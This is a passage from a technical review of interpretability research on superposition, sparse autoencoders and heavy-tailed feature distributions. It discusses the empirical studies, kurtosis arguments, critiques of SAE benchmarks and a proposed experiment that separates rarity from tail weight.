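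This is reasonable evidence for the sparsity that the toy models assume, at least in small models. But it estimates s, the number of features active at once, not the activation probability p. The average p depends on the total number of features, which the sparse coding does not determine. If ten features are active at once, p averages 0.5% with 2,000 features and 0.005% with 200,000. The measurements also do not cover neurons.

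### How often dictionary features fire

Later work mostly uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has its own unit in the SAE, called a latent. Researchers treat the latents as estimates of the model's features and can count how often each latent fires.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They trained SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents. On each token, these SAEs keep only the strongest 64, 128 or 256 latents respectively and set the rest to zero. The average latent therefore fires on about one token in 256, or 0.4%, regardless of how often the model's own features are active.

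A latent that fires this rarely has a kurtosis of at least 254, however its active values are distributed. High kurtosis in such an SAE's latents therefore mainly reflects how many latents its designers allowed to fire.

The design fixes only the average firing frequency, so the spread around it is an empirical finding. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents by how often they fired on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell roughly as a power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts, although 100,000 tokens are too few to measure the frequency of a latent that fires once or twice. The power law also can't hold at the top of the ranking. With 64 of 16,000 latents active and an exponent of 1, the most common latent would have to fire about six times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token.

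The mean squared activation of the latents also fell roughly as a power law, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27, though the fit was somewhat worse. Peter and Søgaard take this as a sign that a small part of the dictionary contributes most of the reconstruction. When they kept only the top-ranked latents, ranking by mean squared activation gave a better reconstruction than ranking by frequency.

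These two exponents give some evidence on whether rare features make up for their rarity with larger values, a question from the toy models. A latent's mean squared activation is its firing frequency multiplied by its mean square when active. Since frequency and mean squared activation fall at similar rates, rare latents probably don't have much larger active values than common ones. This is only a guess, because the two rankings may order the latents differently. If it is right, trained models resemble the fixed-amplitude case, in which a rarer feature has a higher kurtosis but contributes less to the loss.

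The power laws describe how latents differ from one another. As with word frequencies, they don't give the kurtosis of any single latent, which also depends on how its active values vary.

### Which features have their own neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about neurons. It covers seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features that people can name, such as whether a text is in French. For each feature, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use the activations of at most k neurons to predict whether the feature is present. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries most of the information about that feature.

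One group of features consisted of 21 compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors". The researchers looked for neurons that fired on the whole compound but not on either word paired with something else. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. On a broader sample of text, though, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations would have hidden this. In the smallest model, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens were on German words with the same beginning.

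Polysemantic neurons can identify a compound word in combination. In one layer of a language model, three neurons all fired on "social security", and each also fired on many other phrases, but rarely on the same ones. Adding up their activations separated "social security" from nearly every other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. This combination resembles the code that Elhage and colleagues found in their smallest networks, where each feature activated its own pair of neurons.

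To test whether any mixture of neurons would do as well, the researchers compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best coordinates after a random linear transformation of the layer. The single neurons predicted the compounds better, which suggests that the features line up with the neuron axes to some degree.

The features that seemed to have dedicated neurons were properties of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

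It is hard to prove that such a neuron is monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text. Summary statistics can also be misleading. Another neuron, which responds to the titles of scientific papers, classified titles very accurately in the test data, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings.

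At first sight this is what the toy models predict, with rare features sharing neurons and common, important ones getting their own. But compounds differ from languages in several ways at once:

- A given compound is much rarer than French text.
- Two compounds can't end on the same word, so they never interfere by being active together.
- A compound is either present or absent, while the evidence that a passage is in French builds up gradually.
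- Knowing the language of a passage matters far more for predicting the next word.

The two groups also sit in different layers. Any of these differences could explain why one group shares neurons and the other doesn't, and the study can't separate their effects. The second difference makes it especially hard to attribute the sharing to rarity, because features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference even when they are common.

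Comparing models of different sizes removes one of these difficulties, since all seven learned from the same text. The smallest has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature, but the pattern was uneven. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size. Other features seemed to split. For example, a single neuron for words in capitals might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The sparsity of the text cannot explain any of these changes, which fit better with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that the number of neurons matters.

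### Counting features by their share of activation

Probes can only test features that someone has thought of. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* instead estimates how many features a layer represents in total. It trains an SAE on the layer and works out each latent's share of the total activation, qᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

the exponential of the Shannon entropy. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If one latent has half the total and 100 others split the rest equally, F is only 20. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and the paper counts any value above 1 as superposition.

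This is stricter than defining superposition as having more features than dimensions. In the second example, the directions of the 101 latents must overlap if the layer has 50 neurons, but the measure is only 20/50 = 0.4. Rare features contribute little to F by construction, which makes the measure less useful for studying what a network does with them.

The researchers validated the measure on 100 copies of Elhage and colleagues' storage model, with 20 features in five dimensions and activation probabilities from 0.001 to 0.999. The values they obtained through an SAE correlated at 0.94 with those computed directly from the models' weights. Here they did vary feature sparsity, but in a toy model whose response to sparsity was already known.

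The researchers came closest to a contrast in sparsity outside that model with small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As they reduced the number of dimensions in these networks, performance collapsed, and the effective number of features never rose above the number of dimensions. They suggest that the features of such tasks are active too often to share dimensions, since every input requires much the same operations. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often the features were active or make them rarer to see whether they would then share dimensions.

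Another of their experiments shows why F can't be used to count polysemantic neurons. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Earlier work cited in the paper found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network stores each feature in several neurons so that the feature survives when some of them are switched off. The researchers think both can be true, since the extra copies take up room that other features would have used.

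In Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed, the effective number of features peaked in an early layer and fell in the middle ones. The paper gives two values for the peak, 5,600 and 10,000, and describes the larger as 20 times the number of neurons. That implies about 500 neurons, which matches the 512 dimensions of the layer's output, not the roughly 2,000 neurons inside it. Dividing by those 2,000 neurons would give a ratio of about 3 or 5, depending on which peak value is used.

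Gurnee and colleagues also found the strongest signs of superposition in early layers, where neurons had the large weights and negative biases that help a network filter out interference. Deng and colleagues, studying a different kind of model, found the sparsest activations in the first and last layers. Early layers also have a different job from later ones, which includes assembling words and phrases from pieces, so these findings don't establish that sparsity produces superposition layer by layer.

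### Image classifiers under adversarial training

The same measure provides some evidence from vision. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it, so that it learns to resist such changes. Elhage and colleagues suggested that overlapping features make networks easier to fool. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can raise or lower a network's effective number of features. When networks had to separate only two classes of image, the number rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes it usually fell, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on width: single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number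 in the last layers increased up to fourfold.

The researchers conclude that adversarial training adds features that help resist attacks when a network has spare capacity, and removes features when it has little. Several results remain unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it. On sparsity, the experiments mainly show that the number of features depends on the task, the network's width and the training method. The altered images may well have changed how often features were active, but the researchers did not control for that.

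### Interpretable features in untrained networks

All this evidence assumes that sparse, interpretable directions in a model come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

The experiments used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, random numbers replaced all the weights, and in another they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings. To score a latent, a language model wrote a description of it from text examples where the latent fired, then judged from the description alone whether highlighted words in new examples activated the latent.

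In many settings, the SAEs for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as a control, scores dropped to about chance.

Text itself can explain much of this. Suppose a layer's input x is a sum of feature directions dᵢ weighted by values zᵢ, only a few of which are large on any input. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

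Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + z_N(Wd_N).

Only the directions have changed, not the values, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. An SAE can recover the new directions, and its latents will fire on the same inputs as the original features.

In a fully random transformer, each token still has its own fixed vector. Exactly one of about 50,000 tokens is present at each position, so the input is about as sparse as it can be. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on a word such as "season" and whose behaviour is easy to predict from a description. Consistent with this account, the latents of random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on more tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features.

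A layer with an activation function can also preserve sparse structure. Heap and colleagues drew three features from a Lomax distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution whose values are never exactly zero but are occasionally very large, and compressed them into two dimensions. The plotted data formed three arms, one for each feature. After the data passed through a random ReLU network, the arms were still visible and even looked sharper.

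A second possible explanation is that random networks make activations sparser by themselves. When the researchers passed Gaussian data through a random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the data had contained sparse features. They did not determine which explanation accounts for more of their result. The control with fresh token vectors can't resolve this either, because it removed any stable link between the text and the activations, so descriptions based on the text would have failed however sparse the activations were.

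In a randomly initialized network, every neuron has a random weight for every token, so all neurons are polysemantic before training. The token directions also have to overlap, since there are far more of them than dimensions. Both would be true even if the data were dense. Finding sparse features and polysemantic neurons in the same trained model is therefore weak evidence that one produced the other. Comparing the trained model with the same network before training would at least show what training changed.

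### The missing experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained the same realistic architecture on datasets with different sparsity or tail weight and compared the resulting neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests varying feature sparsity in future work, but only for synthetic tasks.

Training the same model on two different collections of text would not isolate the effect of sparsity. Wikipedia and computer code differ in how sparse their features are, but also in how many features there are, how important each is and which ones occur together. Using an SAE to compare the resulting models would add another problem, because a change in the data could alter the SAE as well as the model. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows, under toy assumptions, that an SAE's latents themselves become polysemantic when concepts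 occur together in the data.

The Wikipedia data of Prieto and colleagues would be a better starting point, because each feature is the presence of a known word. Deleting a random share of the words from every passage makes them all rarer by the same factor, and it doesn't disrupt grammar because the data don't record word order. Each remaining word could then be given a random positive or negative value, and the network could be trained to output the absolute value of every word, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiment.

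For a word that originally appears in 10% of passages, three conditions would separate rarity from tail weight.

| Activation probability p | Value when present | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Random sign, fixed size | 10 |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 60 |
| 0.017 | Random sign, fixed size | 60 |

The first two conditions differ only in the shape of the distribution of active values. The last two have the same kurtosis but differ greatly in rarity. If kurtosis alone determines how much neurons mix features, as in the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, the last two should give similar results. If mixing depends instead on how often features occur together, the first two should give more similar results. Scaling every word's values to a variance of 1 would keep words from losing importance merely because they are rare.

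The networks should vary in width, some with fewer neurons than words and some with more, because the toy models with ReLU neurons predict that rarity increases mixing only when neurons are scarce. Jermyn and colleagues found the opposite trend, with rarer features getting more dedicated neurons. Compressing the words before they reach the neurons would show whether that trend also holds for real word statistics.

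Because the words are known, the experimenter could activate them one at a time and count how many each neuron responds to, without needing an SAE. Repeating the count before training, and for several random initializations, would show how much of the mixing was present from the start. Networks trained on rarer words would also need more passages, so that each word appears about as often in their training as in that of the other networks. Otherwise, a difference between the networks' neurons might only mean that one network had learned less.

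A similar experiment could use a model closer to a language model. Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict, at each position, which of 16,000 words had already appeared in the passage. Its feed-forward layer has about 3,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of words. Replacing a random share of the words with a blank token would make the rest rarer without changing the architecture. This would not test tail weight, because a word in this task is either present or absent.

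## What heavy-tailed features mean for interpretation methods

Heavy tails make neurons more likely to mix features, which makes it harder to infer a trained model's features from its activations. But they also leave a pattern in the activations that a suitable method can use to separate the features.

### Why variances are not enough

Suppose two independent features a and b have mean zero and variance 1, and two neurons receive rotated mixtures of them:

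h₁ = a cos θ − b sin θ, h₂ = a sin θ + b cos θ.

Each neuron has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and the covariance between the two neurons is cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. The covariance matrix is the same at every angle, so it contains no information about θ.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. Here every direction has variance 1, so the method cannot distinguish the directions of a and b from any others. Real activations are usually correlated or have unequal variances, but a linear transformation called whitening removes the correlations and makes the variances equal. If the features are independent and no more numerous than the dimensions, whitening turns any mixture of them into a rotation like this one, and covariance alone is not enough to identify that rotation.

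If a and b are both Gaussian, their joint distribution is round. Rotating it changes nothing, so no method can find θ from the activations alone. Independent component analysis can find the rotation if at most one of the independent features is Gaussian. It can handle one because, once it has found all the others, only one direction perpendicular to them remains. With two Gaussian features, every rotation of the plane they span fits the data equally well.

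Kurtosis offers one way to find the angle. For independent features with unit variance, the mixture a cos θ + b sin θ has excess kurtosis

(κ_a − 3) cos⁴θ + (κ_b − 3) sin⁴θ.

The table gives the kurtosis of the mixture when both features have the same distribution.

| Features | 0° (a alone) | 15° | 30° | 45° (equal mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign, p = 0.01 | 100 | 87.9 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
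| Laplace, never zero | 6 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform, never zero | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 2.4 |

When two features have equally heavy tails, every mixture has lower kurtosis than either of them. If their tails differ, a mixture can have higher kurtosis than the lighter-tailed feature. For example, an equal mixture of features with κ = 100 and κ = 6 has κ = 28. Kurtosis still falls as we turn away from either feature's direction, so a method can find each feature at a local peak in kurtosis.

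For uniform features, the directions are at the lowest points instead. Recovery therefore requires only non-Gaussian features, whereas the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues shares dimensions only when κ is above 3.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, show how linear and nonlinear learning rules differ on natural images. In their model, a neuron changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding input multiplied by a function of the neuron's total input. If that function is linear, the rule maximises variance and finds nothing in whitened images. If it is a cube, the rule maximises the fourth moment, which is the same as maximising kurtosis when the mean is zero and the variance is fixed. The cube and six other nonlinear functions all produced localised edge detectors, and reversing their signs produced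 random-looking patterns. They also show that sparse coding and independent component analysis are versions of this rule.

### When features outnumber dimensions

A rotation can't separate more features than there are dimensions. Finding the feature directions and reading the feature values then become separate problems.

In theory, the layer's activations still determine the directions of independent features, but under the stricter conditions that no feature is Gaussian and no two lie on the same line. An antipodal pair breaks the second condition, so the layer stores only x₁ − x₂, which looks like a single feature. An SAE can still separate the two if they are never negative and rarely occur together, because its latents are normally nonnegative.

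Kurtosis alone may also be too crude to identify features. Suppose a plane holds three independent features with equal kurtosis κ, in directions 120 degrees apart. Every direction in the plane then has the same kurtosis, 3 + (κ − 3)/2, so a search for the highest kurtosis can't pick out the features, although a plot of sufficiently rare features would show clear arms along their three directions. A method has to use more information about the distribution than its kurtosis, as sparse coding does by looking for a few directions that explain each input.

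Even if we know the features' directions, we can recover their values only if few features are active at once. The limit depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as s² to read every combination of up to s active features, while compressed sensing decoders need about s log(N/s), where N is the total number of features. The usual SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, needs much less computation than those decoders, but the compressed sensing guarantee does not cover it.

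### The kurtosis of a neuron's own activations

High feature kurtosis favours polysemantic neurons, yet researchers sometimes treat high kurtosis in a neuron's activations as a sign that it is selective. There is no contradiction, because mixing lowers kurtosis. If a neuron adds up M independent features with equal variance, equal weights and the same kurtosis κ, its input has kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)/M.

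If each feature has a kurtosis of κ = 100, a dedicated neuron also has a kurtosis of 100, while a neuron that mixes ten features has 12.7 and one that mixes a hundred has about 4. The neurons in a layer can therefore all look almost Gaussian even when the features are heavy-tailed.

The formula also shows why we can't infer the number of features a neuron mixes from its kurtosis. A kurtosis of 12.7 fits ten random-sign features with p = 0.01 and a single one with p = 0.079 equally well.

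Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five trained GPT2 models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all five. For each neuron in one model, they measured its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

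Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT2 passed this test. The proportion was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT2. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text. The inputs to their activation functions had very high kurtosis and were usually negative but occasionally very positive. Other neurons typically had a kurtosis of about 3.

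We would expect this if universal neurons are dedicated to rare features and other neurons mix many features. But Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons for agreement between models, not for being monosemantic. A neuron dedicated to one dense, Gaussian feature would also have a kurtosis of 3.

Kurtosis was measured before the activation function, which matters because high kurtosis after it may reflect little more than a negative bias. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a Gaussian input and fires only when that input is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Its output has a kurtosis of about 190, even if the input is a sum of thousands of features.

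### When an SAE recovers the true features

An SAE relies on feature sparsity rather than on kurtosis as such. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and encodes and decodes activations with the same weights. Its input comes from a model that stores features in pairs and polygons.

One of the best solutions provably copies the model's feature directions. The latents are then ReLU(WᵀWx), which is the storage model's readout without biases. The latents can still have the wrong values. In one example, three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two form an antipodal pair. The latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears.

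These errors vanish as features become extremely rare, because almost every input that has any active features then has just one. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, copying the true directions is the only optimal solution for an SAE with one latent per feature, apart from reordering the latents.

The proof requires that no two directions overlap positively, which limits it to at most 2D features in D dimensions. The researchers' synthetic experiment used 200 features in 20 dimensions, well beyond that limit. The theorem does not guarantee exact recovery there, but the average number of features that activated each latent still fell as the features became rarer.

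The proofs by Cui and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. In the example above, the layer stores only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8, so the information is lost before the SAE receives its input. An SAE with biases, or a decoder that searches for the best sparse explanation, might also recover features that this simplified SAE can't.

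Their proposed remedy gives more weight in the reconstruction loss to input dimensions that seem closer to monosemantic, judging by their variance. On synthetic data with less sparse features, this reduced the error in the recovered features. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average automated interpretability score across 12 layers from about 76% to 80%.

The second result is weaker evidence because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for random and trained transformers often get similar scores of this kind. The indicator is also limited for whitened activations, because every dimension has the same variance and the weights would all be equal.

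### Latents that merge features

The theory of Cui and colleagues assumes that features are independent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* examines what happens when features occur together and the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. In its main model, features are either 0 or 1, their directions are at right angles to each other, and each latent represents one feature or the sum of several.

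When two features are both present, a latent for their sum removes two units of squared error, while a latent for only one of them removes one unit. An SAE that can use only a few latents per input can therefore reduce its error by merging features that often appear together.

The case of three features and two latents gives a precise condition. Suppose the SAE has latents for features j and k and ignores i. It can replace the latent for j with one for i + j. This removes the error whenever i and j occur together and creates an error whenever j occurs without i. If both latents can be active at once, merging is better when

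P(i and j) > P(j without i),

which means that i is present on more than half the inputs that contain j.

Rarity by itself doesn't affect this condition, which depends on how often each feature is present when the other is, rather than on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose i and j each have p = 0.01, and each is present 60% of the time that the other is. Ignoring i then gives a loss of 0.01, and merging gives 0.008. If the overlap is only 40%, merging gives a loss of 0.012, so separate latents are better, although the features are still strongly correlated. Two independent features with p = 0.6 should be merged, even though they are uncorrelated.

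In experiments with 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions had to overlap, forcing the latents to be more monosemantic raised the reconstruction error or the number of active latents. A real SAE may have enough latents to avoid some merging of features into a single latent, but a tight limit on how many can be active still encourages it. A polysemantic latent therefore does not prove that the model itself mixes those features.

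### SAEs with nearly untrained directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found real features. They began with synthetic activations made from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with an average of about 20 active.

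In the first version, every feature had p = 0.00625. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The data therefore contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three designs failed for some other reason, such as their looser limits on latent activity.

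Kurtosis alone would have helped little here. If all active values were equal, each feature would have a kurtosis of nearly 160. But projecting the activations onto a feature's true direction would give a kurtosis of about 3.3, compared with 3.1 for a random direction, because interference from thousands of other features hides the heavy tail.

In the second version, activation probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

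Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. The first kept the latents' output directions fixed at random values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent fires. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token, averaged over three runs.

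| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second score measures how well a single latent can identify a named property, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The third measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. In a separate test of how accurately written descriptions predict when latents fire, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

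### How close the scores really are

The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each score, but no single restricted SAE matched the fully trained SAE on every score. In 30 comparisons across several layers and models, the fully trained SAE had significantly better reconstruction every time, better one-latent accuracy 21 times and better editing 20 times.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a limit of 0.8 still allows substantial learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the maximum similarity with an orthogonal direction from 0.6 to about 0.31. One-latent accuracy was then 0.64 and the editing score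 0.68, so much of the performance survived even when the directions could move only a little.

The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a Llama model, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores in that model are therefore weak evidence that the two SAEs are equally good.

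*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found another problem with the one-latent test: its scores vary noticeably between random seeds, even on the same SAE. Two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72. This weakens the claim that the SAEs perform equally well, but it supports the broader argument that the test can't certify an SAE. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five needs a difference of only 0.004 and would make a better comparison.

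Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the accuracy test with five latents, since SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents and testing them one at a time could be unfair. The best restricted SAEs scored only 3% to 8% below the trained ones. They also defend testing single latents on the grounds that people usually label and edit latents individually.

A search found no published reply directly to the paper by Korznikov and colleagues. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a defence of SAEs for steering (changing a model's behaviour through its activations), but that defence responds to AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines did better than SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

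Some measures do change a lot when random numbers replace part of a trained SAE. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates how many latents have an appreciable effect on a model's output. The count was 328 for a trained SAE and fell to 225 when random output directions replaced the trained ones. A random encoder raised it to 3,040 because nearly every latent became active. But in a toy model with known features, the SAEs recovered none of the directions that mattered. A measure can therefore distinguish trained parts from random ones without showing that the latents match the model's features.

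### Reading single neurons

Kurtosis before the activation function is a reasonable way to choose neurons to examine, but it isn't enough to show that a neuron is monosemantic. That also requires looking beyond the strongest activations, on enough text to include rare features. A feature with p = 0.000001 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a million independent tokens, and it takes about three million tokens to reduce that chance to 5%. A neuron's measured kurtosis can also be far too low if the sample misses its rarest feature.

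A kurtosis near 3 is no reason to ignore a neuron, because the neuron may help represent many heavy-tailed features. A method that combines neurons may be able to separate those features.

### Rare features that a dictionary misses

In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments with unequal feature frequencies, the most common tenth of the features account for roughly 60% of the variance, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the entire rarest half and lose almost no explained variance. When active values are similar in size, the rarest features also have the highest kurtosis, so the features with the heaviest tails are the easiest for an SAE to miss.

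A model may represent a concept even if its SAE has no latent for it. If researchers can name the concept in advance, they can train a classifier to detect it from the full activations. They can also train the SAE on text where the concept is more common, which makes the SAE more likely to represent it. However, the concept may also occur with other concepts more often in such text, and the SAE might then merge them.

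### Choosing synthetic data for a test

Gaussian features are a poor test of whether a method can find feature directions. No method can find them once the data are whitened, and a method that succeeds before whitening may be relying entirely on differences in variance. Dense features are also a poor test when they outnumber the dimensions, because too many may be active at once for any decoder to recover their values. A method that fails on either kind of data might still work on sparse features.

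Gaussian data are useful as a control. Researchers can generate Gaussian activations with the same covariance as a model's real activations, then run an interpretation method on both. Covariance is enough to explain anything the method finds equally well in both.

A more realistic test uses known sparse features that differ in frequency and sometimes co-occur, and reports how many the method recovers at each frequency. It should also check when the latents fire. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, matched latents to known features if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 77% never did. On real activations, a new method should clearly beat the restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues over several runs.
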